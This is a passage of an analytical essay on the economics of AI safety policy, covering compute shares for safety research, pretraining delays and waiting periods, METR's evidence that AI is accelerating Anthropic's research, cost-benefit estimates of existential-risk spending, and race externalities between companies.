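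Mixed work, which makes models both safer and more capable, gives safety researchers better tools but may also leave them less time before the most dangerous models arrive. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In its simulations, a regulator loses little by setting a constant share for safety research before anyone knows how well that research works, unless the research also advances capability. In that case, the fixed share has drawbacks that the regulator did not expect.

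### Whether a third would be enough

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They argue that humanity is spending vast resources on making AI more powerful and far less on making it safe, and note that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They also argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

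This is a good case for a large increase but a weaker one for a third in particular, because the same reasons would support a quarter or a half. The 1–3% figure is also a share of publications across the whole field, so it doesn't measure how far any one company's budget is from the target.

The proposal might slow progress less than it seems to. Gan assumes that a company at full speed puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Research therefore takes 55% in total. If a third of that went to safety research, it would get about 18% of the company's computing power, 3.7 times as much as before, and capability research would fall from 50% to about 37%.

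Gan also assumes that the speed of capability research rises with the square root of its computing power, so that a company needs four times as much to go twice as fast. Capability research would therefore run at about 86% of its former speed:

√(36.7 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.86

If the square-root assumption is roughly right, a company could nearly quadruple its safety research with a slowdown of about 14%. The money involved would still be large, since a third of what Anthropic spent on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 is about $2 billion.

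But a third can't be the measure of whether an effort is large enough, because it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Gan's own results illustrate this. He tests a plan that takes computing power from customers, gives it to safety research and spends relatively more of it early. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the plan reduces it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same plan reduces it to 14%. Gan says these results depend on judgments about risk, and they aren't forecasts. The plan removes a great deal of risk in both cases, but hardly anyone would call the remaining risk acceptable.

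An average share also doesn't show when the work happens. OpenAI's 2023 promise, for example, would have let the company spend its whole safety budget in the first year or in the fourth. In Gan's model, spending it in the first year gives more protection, because what researchers learn early reduces every later danger.

The source of the extra computing power for safety also matters. Diverting it from capability research delays dangerous models, while diverting it from serving customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers more time but also prolongs people's exposure to each model's risks. Two companies that devote the same share of their computing power to safety could therefore face different dangers.

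Gan calculates that capability research is the cheaper source once it uses more than 64% of a company's computing power. He thinks one company has passed that point, because its 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure matches Anthropic's prospectus, but it doesn't quite support his conclusion. According to Tom's Hardware, up to 7% of the total may have gone to people using Claude for free. That could leave 66%, which still includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude and its safety research, so capability research alone could easily be below 64%.

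A fixed share still has some practical advantages. Unlike a fixed sum, it grows with the company. In Gan's scenario, where computing power doubles every six months, a 5% share provides twice as much computing power after half a year. Anthropic's spending on computing power has recently grown at about that pace. A fixed share is also easier to write into law than a demand for low risk. Inspectors can already detect large numbers of chips and tell whether a job on them is training a model or serving customers.

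It would be much harder to tell whether a training job was safety research, and none of OpenAI's four outside assessors is assigned to check what share of the company's computing power goes to safety.

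## Forecasts of what a delay achieves

Anthropic's next model will start pretraining at least six weeks late. In his December post, Lifland estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of the delay's length. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of AI development, which the group also uses to compare other ways of slowing down.

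### Why six weeks can shrink to a few days

While a company delays pretraining, its researchers can still make progress by looking for more efficient training methods and using reinforcement learning to improve existing models. Anthropic has continued small-scale internal research during its pretraining delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

When pretraining does begin, the newer methods make up some of the lost time. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods make training ten times as efficient every year. In six weeks, efficiency rises by about 30%:

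10^(6/52) ≈ 1.30

A run that would have taken 17 weeks now takes about 13, so the model is finished two weeks late instead of six. The company would make up less time if it could have adopted some of the new methods partway through the original run. It would make up more if more chips had arrived by January, which is likely at a company whose spending on computing power nearly quadrupled in a year.

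AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction on training can cause rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly and progress can return to roughly where it would have been. A six-week delay meets the first condition if Anthropic starts pretraining at full scale in January. The second depends on how the company uses its chips during the delay. If they sit idle, it loses that computing time for good, but if researchers use them for experiments, the later training run benefits from what they learn.

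### How the model works

The AI Futures model measures progress by effective computing power, which combines the computing power used in training, *C*, with the efficiency of the software, *S*:

effective computing power = *C* × *S*

If a new method gets the same result from half as many chips, *S* has doubled.

*S* rises through research. Research effort, *R*, depends on the computing power available for experiments, the work of human researchers and the work of AI systems that help them. The model then sets

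growth rate of *S* = *R* ÷ *S*^*d*

where *d* measures how much harder improvements become to find once researchers have made the easy ones. If *d* is 1, a company whose software is twice as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

Better software produces more capable AI, which adds to research effort, *R*, and so improves the software faster. But each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If *R* grows faster than *S*^*d*, progress accelerates, and if it grows more slowly, progress slows down even though AI is helping. Much of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement is about which will happen.

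The group has to estimate *d*, the growth in chips and staff, and how much AI contributes at each level of capability. Some of these estimates are rough. For example, the group polled AI researchers to estimate how strongly software progress depends on computing power for experiments. It therefore runs the model many times with different values and reports the median result.

Comparing the dates of the two most important milestones with and without a policy shows how much delay the policy causes in the model. The first milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is as good at AI research as the best people and could fully automate it. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate nearly all white-collar work.

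### What waiting periods do

A pretraining delay holds back *C* once, while a waiting period holds back *R* every time a company builds a better model, because the new model can't help with capability research until the period ends. Mynavi News adds that the period gives human researchers time to study a new model's properties.

Lifland gave these medians in December 2026:

| Measure | What it postpones | Median postponement |
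|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

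The 14-day rule looks much smaller than the six-week delay but achieves several times as much, mainly because it repeats. Each repetition costs less than 14 days, since researchers carry on with the older model while they wait. If the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *D* days loses

*D* × (1 − 1/*r*)

days of progress. With *r* = 1.5, a 14-day wait loses about 4.7 days, so three such models would add up to the two weeks in the table. With *r* = 2, each wait loses seven days and two models would be enough. The second milestone moves further than the first because more models come before it, and probably also because each of them speeds up research by more.

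The forecasts assume conditions that favour the policy. The 14-day figures assume that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly drives its own development, although Amodei has called the rule an experiment. For the longer period, Lifland says he is "generously assuming" that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic's own rule covers models that advance the frontier. If it doesn't cover small updates, researchers can use them immediately and the rule will achieve less.

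Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day period would delay the arrival of superintelligence by 126 days, which is in the same range as Lifland's estimate. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

### How far to trust the estimates

In July the group that built this model called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and a finding that Anthropic's delay has a tiny effect helps its case. Still, there is little sign that the group tilted the figures. Lifland wrote that the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, and he called the 14-day rule "non-negligible". The group also publishes an online version in which readers can explore the trajectories. Its members may well, however, have started with a stronger belief in rapid feedback than most economists would.

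One reason the estimate of two to three days could be too low is that a company has to spend computing power to benefit from a new method, so a delayed training run delays that benefit. The formula leaves this out, because multiplying *C* by *S* applies each new method to all the training a company has ever done, as if old models improved without retraining.

The medians also summarise wide distributions. Suppose that a delay postpones danger by two days in nine simulations out of ten and by 60 days in the tenth. The median is two days, but the average is nearly eight:

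0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8

Someone deciding whether a delay is worthwhile should care about both the average and the worst cases, but Lifland's post mainly gives medians.

The most serious doubt is whether AI speeds up its own development. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a rival model which assumes that it does not, and which measures progress by the length of task an AI system can complete. In this model, algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing power, so halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in task length. The paper concedes that the assumption of no speedup from AI is contestable. If it were right, a rule against using new AI systems for research would achieve nothing, because those systems would not have helped.

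An essay from Epoch AI takes a position between the two. Its author thinks research is limited by whichever is scarcer: researchers and equipment, or the ability to divide up their work and combine the results. For most of history, researchers and equipment were usually scarcer, but a company that suddenly has millions of AI researchers may be unable to coordinate them. There would then still be feedback, but it would be weaker than the number of AI researchers would suggest.

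In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it is less clear how much this automation would accelerate capabilities.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence on feedback so far comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, to compare how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

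Unreleased models account for part of that figure. METR had results from three that finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that an earlier Anthropic document, written without the newest of these results, put the acceleration at 1.7 times.

METR was confident that the computing power used for training had not started to grow faster. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it said this figure was very uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 1.9 times. Staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it does little research entirely on its own.

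This is evidence against the rival model, in which progress should not have sped up unless growth in computing power did. But it doesn't refute that model, because the model also includes computing power for experiments, which may have grown faster than computing power for training.

METR gave much less weight to what employees said about their own speed. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because faster employees don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Someone who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for chips to run the experiment.

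Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated in July that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and noted that others at METR disagreed with him.

The main finding also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, such as programming problems with a right answer, and may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress during the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. METR's range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, is wider than the statistical interval. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the investigation and said it had no confidence in the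 conclusion. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

There are good reasons to believe that AI research accelerated substantially. METR takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. thezvi points out that METR's team had not expected a large speed-up, so its expectations are less likely to have biased the result. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of the conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that he defended the redactions by saying the details could give others "a road map" for going faster.

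### What a week is worth at twice the speed

If Anthropic's capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in 2025, a one-week pause delays as much progress as a two-week pause would have then. But the company also needs more weeks of delay to bring its average pace over a year back to the 2025 level. If it did this by stopping completely for part of the year, it would have to stop for 1 − 1/*v* of the year, where *v* is its speed relative to the 2025 pace when it isn't paused.

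| Speed relative to the old pace | Share of the year stopped | Weeks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 23% | 12 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate from the index) | 47% | 25 |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 67% | 35 |

Even using METR's low figure, Anthropic would need to stop all work for twelve weeks a year to return to the 2025 pace. Its six-week delay stopped only one kind of work. The 2025 pace is also a modest target, since few critics thought it was slow enough.

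Safety researchers also have better AI tools than they did a year ago, so they should get more done each week, though the gain is probably uneven. AI helps most with work that is easy to check, including finding and fixing many security flaws. It is much harder to check a judgment about whether a model is honest when nobody is watching, and researchers may fall further behind on that problem as AI speeds up other work.

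### The safety work done in the meantime

Anthropic's best reply to Lifland's estimate is that the delay was meant for security and alignment work, so a fair assessment has to include what the company did with that time. Lifland allows for this, since he offers his estimate of two to three days only as an assessment "from a capabilities delay perspective".

The order of the work can matter more than the date a capability arrives. If Anthropic finishes its restricted computing clusters in December and trains the new model in January, the clusters protect the weights from the first day. Without the delay, a thief might have had several weeks to copy them from a less secure system. Order also matters for pretraining data, which the company is reviewing, because it can't change what a finished run learned from. It matters less for reinforcement learning environments, which Anthropic can improve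 between rounds of training.

The number of people involved is also fairly large. A hundred people working for six weeks do more than 11 years of work. Anthropic could have moved some of them without delaying anything, but it took many from the pretraining team, who would otherwise have been busy with the new run.

This reply is strong enough that nobody should judge the whole delay by the figure of two to three days. But it needs evidence that the work got done, and so far Anthropic has mostly described what its staff are working on. People could judge the delay by the company's own standard if Anthropic published a list of what staff had to finish before pretraining could start, with an outside evaluator's check of each item.

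### Limits on research computing power

A government could also slow development by limiting how many chips a company uses for capability research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else.

That would be an enormous change. Measured against the 66% or more that Anthropic spends on training, research and internal use, a limit of 5% would cut capability research to something like a thirteenth of its computing power. On Gan's square-root assumption, that research would run at about 28% of its former speed:

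√(5 ÷ 66) ≈ 0.28

The group expects safety research to also benefit capabilities somewhat, equivalent to about another 5%, which would raise the result to 39%. By either figure, while it lasted, a limit like this would slow a company far more than a six-week delay does.

A company could try to get around the safety minimum by paying a customer to generate training data with the company's models and then buying the data back. To prevent this, the group would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. It would also make companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety research, so a company that passed off capability research as safety research would be paying for work that its competitors got for free. The group would start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it once the system worked.

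The group also considered a rule similar to Amodei's waiting period but much stricter, under which companies could use, in their AI research, only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Its modelling suggests that this rule would allow faster progress than the limits on computing power at first, but slower progress later, when AI is more capable. The group considers time more valuable at that later stage because the danger is greater and the AI can help more with safety research.

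The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, likewise warns that pausing and restarting too early may add no time to the critical period, and could even shorten it. Since nobody knows when that period will begin, he prefers limits that a government can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and, once a company crosses one, giving it incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to new uses for existing AI. This plan has little downside if the danger never appears, but it works only if somebody notices in time that a company has crossed a threshold, and METR's researchers were surprised by an acceleration that was already under way.

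ChinaTalk thinks a limit on American computing power would shrink the American lead over China but probably not eliminate it, contrary to the usual objection that China would overtake the United States. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its chips loses only about 0.3 of a step. The other reason is that Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and research, so slower American progress would slow them too. ChinaTalk estimates that without that help they would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap.

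Limits on computing power have a clear advantage over waiting periods because they don't depend on AI speeding up its own development. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* includes no such feedback, but AI that can reliably complete month-long tasks still arrives seven years later than the recent trend suggests if computing power grows only as fast as OpenAI projects. Under the same assumptions, a waiting period would delay nothing. It would also cost companies very little, which is why the AI Futures Project hopes people who doubt rapid self-improvement might accept one.

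## Economic estimates of how much should be spent

Strict limits on research computing power would cost AI companies and their customers far more than a short delay would. Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how much people would give up to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) tried to calculate this from the value of a statistical life, a number that US government agencies already use.

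Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

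Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies this value to a 1% chance that AI kills everyone:

$10,000,000 × 1% = $100,000 per person

That $100,000 is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, which he puts at about $85,000. If the danger comes within twenty years, the sum is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP.

The calculation assumes that the money removes the whole risk. If it removes only half, people should pay at most $50,000 each, or $2,500 a year, which is about 3% of GDP. If it removes a tenth, the limit is $500 a year. These figures are the most that reducing the risk is worth, not budgets. If people could halve the risk for $200 a year each, they should pay only $200.

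Jones also compares AI with Covid. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people cut back on economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. But Jones acknowledges that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) notes that the cases also differ because people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, whereas a country that prevents an AI disaster protects everyone else as well.

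### The full model

Jones then models a person who divides an income *y* between consumption and reducing the risk. The person chooses the spending on risk, *x*, that makes this sum as large as possible:

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

Here *u* is the satisfaction the person gets from what is left to consume, and *δ*(*x*) is the chance of extinction after the spending. *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life if there is no extinction, and *β* discounts it slightly because it lies in the future. Spending more means consuming less now in return for a better chance of survival. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, reduces this to the rule that spending should continue until preventing one more expected death costs $10 million.

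Spending lowers the risk along a curve:

*δ*(*x*) = *δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ* × e^(−*αx*)]

*δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of that risk that money can remove, and *α* is how effective the money is. In the baseline case, the initial risk is 1%, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. The danger comes once, after ten years, and the person ignores future generations.

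| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
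| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. From this last figure he draws his main conclusion, that most scenarios justify spending at least 1%.

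The best level of spending is zero when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. This happens if the initial risk is 0.1%, or if spending is one fifth as effective as in the baseline.

In fewer than 2% of the runs, optimal spending falls between zero and 1% of GDP. This all-or-nothing pattern arises partly because the curve assumes that the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the next, so if the first billion isn't worth spending, later billions aren't either. In a real research field, the first projects are often the cheapest and most useful, so a modest budget would probably be worthwhile even in many of the runs that give zero.

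### A problem with the results

A simple check suggests that these percentages are much too high. In the baseline, spending $85,000 per person lowers each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, or $34 million per death avoided. That is more than three times the value Jones places on a life. Yet optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or about $134,000 per person, for a cut in risk worth about $33,000.

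The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but treats the whole ten-year period as a single unit when counting the cost, so ten years of sacrifice count as only one. Dividing the value of a life by the number of years in the period corrects this. The best level of spending then falls to zero in the baseline and in every other row of the table except the last, where it falls to about 3% of GDP.

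A result from computer security supports the same conclusion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports Gordon and Loeb's finding that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The limit also holds for the curve Jones uses. With his expected loss of $100,000 per person, spending should not exceed about $37,000 per person.

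Jones chose cautious inputs, so the correction doesn't show that low spending is right. He cites a survey led by Katja Grace of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With an initial risk of 5% and everything else unchanged, the corrected model gives optimal spending of about 8% of GDP a year.

The case for spending 1% of GDP can be made without the model. Over ten years, it would cost about $8,500 per person, so if a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. On Jones's baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by a little over 0.03 points, which is not enough. But those assumptions about what money can achieve are guesses, and rather pessimistic ones. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion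 a year, "straightforward to justify". Over a decade, that spending would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 points to be worth its cost.

Even a correct estimate of the best level of spending would not show that an effort is adequate, because cost-benefit analysis finds the point at which more spending stops being worthwhile, however much risk remains. In Jones's original baseline, the remaining risk is a 1 in 150 chance that everyone dies.

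### The ordinary case for prevention

Shulman and Thornley use the same value of life but ask the narrower question of whether one particular set of measures is worth its cost. They want to show that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations are given no weight. The measures address pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and Shulman and Thornley expect them to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

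They assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define such a catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

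Governments usually count future benefits for less than present ones. If benefits are discounted at a steep 7% a year and all arrive at the end of the decade, the total falls to $646 billion, which is still more than 1.5 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic, which makes the benefits over five times the cost. If they also value a life at $11.8 million and use a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

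Most of the money in these figures is for defence against pandemics. Shulman and Thornley set aside at most $10 billion of it for AI safety and governance, or about $1 billion a year. By their most cautious method, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. This is a strong argument for spending $10 billion on AI safety and governance, but it does little to support spending 1% of GDP, which would cost trillions over a decade.

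Shulman and Thornley are also far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce the risk. If $400 billion cuts it by 0.1 percentage points, each dollar achieves roughly 20 times as much as the first dollars do in Jones's baseline. Neither estimate has much evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by imagining a large number of worlds that fit what is known about this one, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it probably is for all the measures together, but nobody can check the claim.

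The size of the risk is uncertain too. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warns that the researchers' survey answers may reflect overconfidence and the wording of the questions. He quotes a former president of the main association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the questions took the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley, who rely partly on similar surveys, concede that small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on the answers to an earlier survey.

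Uncertainty of this kind doesn't automatically favour spending less. Lashkari mentions decision-makers who dislike unknown odds and plan for the worst probability they find plausible. Such a decision-maker who thinks the risk lies between 0.1% and 5% would plan for 5%.

### Whether extinction is just many deaths

Both calculations treat the death of everyone as the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier doubts that people see it this way and tests the idea on asteroids, which could also cause extinction. She estimates, generously, that American asteroid defence has cost $3 billion and has lowered the chance of losing the whole US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. For a population of 340 million, this implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

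Her estimate treats an asteroid large enough to destroy a city as if it would kill every American. Excluding those asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still low.

The asteroid budget reflects government decisions and is only weak evidence of what people want. Chevalier reports a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. She also suggests that people may find very small probabilities hard to judge, which fits the experiments on scope insensitivity. If saving a life from asteroids really costs $0.75 million, that is much less than the government is willing to spend to save a life on the roads, which suggests that the United States should have spent more on asteroid defence.

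### When to spend

A large budget can be spent too early or too late. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, presents a model for charitable donors. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

In the model, donors can invest their money or spend it. Invested money grows, which is a reason to wait. Spending buys safety research or influence over the companies building AGI, both of which take time to build up. The outcome depends on how much research and influence the donors have when AGI arrives, because money still unspent by then can no longer help.

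The chance of success rises slowly with preparation at first, then steeply, and then levels off. A small fund may therefore do better by saving until it can afford enough preparation to reach the steep part, while a large fund should spend quickly to get there.

The best spending rate depends heavily on when AGI arrives. For a safety problem of medium difficulty, donors should spend about 30% of their money each year if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, about 12% if that date is 2040, and about 10% if it is 2050. The highest rate, 35%, applies when AGI comes early and the problem is hard. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were spending at most 3% a year.

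Some money is worth keeping to spend shortly before AGI arrives. If donors got six months' clear warning of AGI and could spend a tenth of their remaining money in that time, the model's measure of success would be 36% higher than with no warning.

The inputs are rough, and Cook wrote that he had spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of them. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, so it leaves out much of what people now propose. But its general lesson holds up well, because a donor who expects AGI soon has little time to benefit from investment returns. Savings can also be lost. More than half of the wealth that Cook and Corlouer counted among likely donors belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month.

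### How much money a field can use

Even if spending 1% of GDP is worthwhile in principle, safety research may not be able to use that much money. A field needs experienced people to supervise newcomers, and funders need time to tell good projects from bad. Cook and Corlouer wrote in 2022 that funders seemed to lack both the capacity to vet proposals and enough promising projects that could grow.

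Their model assumes that doubling research spending speeds up research by only 23%. On that assumption a budget ten times as large would merely double the speed, and one 1,000 times as large would raise it about eightfold:

1,000^0.3 ≈ 8

The returns could improve over several years, as new researchers finish training and start to supervise others. A budget that doubles every year for five years would therefore probably achieve more than the same money spent at once.

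Jones thinks the right amount is far above present spending. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. The best available total for philanthropy runs only to October 2022. By then the funder Open Philanthropy had given $243.5 million to work on AI risk since its first grant in 2015. Cook and Corlouer guessed that this was two thirds of all such giving, which would make the total about $365 million. A single year of spending at 1% of GDP would be about 850 times that total.

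That comparison leaves out what AI companies spend on safety, which they don't publish. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply that it would spend about 6% of $310 billion a year on computing power, so its spending on computing power for safety would be at most that much.

Besides hiring people to work on safety, a society can reduce AI risk by slowing development and giving up some of the output that faster development would have produced. A shortage of supervisors doesn't limit how much output it can give up. The 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during Covid was also mostly forgone output, and almost none of it was research spending. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development itself, so it may not make sense to treat safety spending and slower progress as separate choices.

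### What caution gives up

Slowing down delays the benefits of AI, and a fair estimate has to include that loss. Jones modeled this tradeoff in an earlier paper, from 2024. In the model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone, and people must decide how large a chance to accept.

How much risk of dying from AI people should accept depends mostly on how quickly extra income loses its value to them. If doubling their income halves the value of another dollar, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If the value falls to a quarter or less, they should accept at most 2%, because no amount of extra consumption makes up for losing the rest of their lives. But if AI also halves death rates, even these cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, because they would be exchanging one chance of dying for another.

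Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach similar conclusions about growth. They ask how much risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for everyone should accept if AI would raise growth to 30% a year. If doubling income halves the value of an extra dollar, the answer is 45%. If that value falls somewhat faster, as they consider realistic, the answer is 0.28%, and if it falls faster still, about 0.001%. A modest change in one assumption about human preferences changes the answer more than 100-fold. They add that the few people likely to make the decision, such as political leaders and heads of AI companies, seem unusually willing to take such risks.

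The 2024 results compare building AI now with never building it, which isn't the choice governments and companies face in practice. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, written for effective altruists, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and accounts for the economic growth that would happen without AI. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

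A temporary delay sacrifices much less than giving AI up. Suppose that AI would lower each person's chance of dying from 1% a year to 0.5%. A year's delay would then add half a percentage point to each person's risk of dying, and would be worthwhile for people alive today if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than that. A six-week delay would have to lower it by only about 0.06 points. In Gan's simulations, under the plan that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, customers lose 11.5% of the AI services they would otherwise have had during the takeoff period, about two months' worth. Anyone who believes the starting risk is that high should readily accept this loss.

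### Why companies stop short

All these estimates concern what society should spend. A company setting its own budget has reason to spend less, because it pays for its precautions but would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster. Economists call harm that falls on others an externality.

Suppose a safety measure costs a company $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $10 billion to society, five times its cost. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can't lose more than that, so the measure is worth at most $1 billion to them. A company that considered only its own finances would therefore refuse the measure, even though society would benefit from it.

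The comparison is less one-sided for a delay. Customers usually gain more from a useful product than they pay for it, so a delay also deprives them of a benefit that the company doesn't count. By itself, this would make companies too willing to wait. Competition makes them less willing, because a company that arrives first takes customers from its rivals, which benefits its shareholders but not society.

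Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models both the prize for arriving first and the shared danger. In an illustrative version with three companies, the takeoff period lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule on research computing. One company holding back alone achieves much less than the common rule. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule. However, real companies would be reluctant to publish, and open publication would also help malicious users.

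Jones described the race to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. Shulman and Thornley add that, other things being equal, the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release a dangerous system. A company's confidence in its own caution is therefore poor evidence that it is being careful enough.

Countries face a similar problem. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so it wouldn't be worthwhile for the United States to fund alone, but it would be for a group of countries that shared the cost. Chevalier expects some countries to let others pay. She also worries that if the United States slowed its AI development, poorer countries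 with more to gain from fast growth might take greater risks and undo part of the benefit.

Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would raise the price of computing power for every company, so none would fall behind its domestic rivals by paying it. It would probably also slow development a little, even if safety researchers could not use all the money.

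## Standards that begin from an acceptable level of risk

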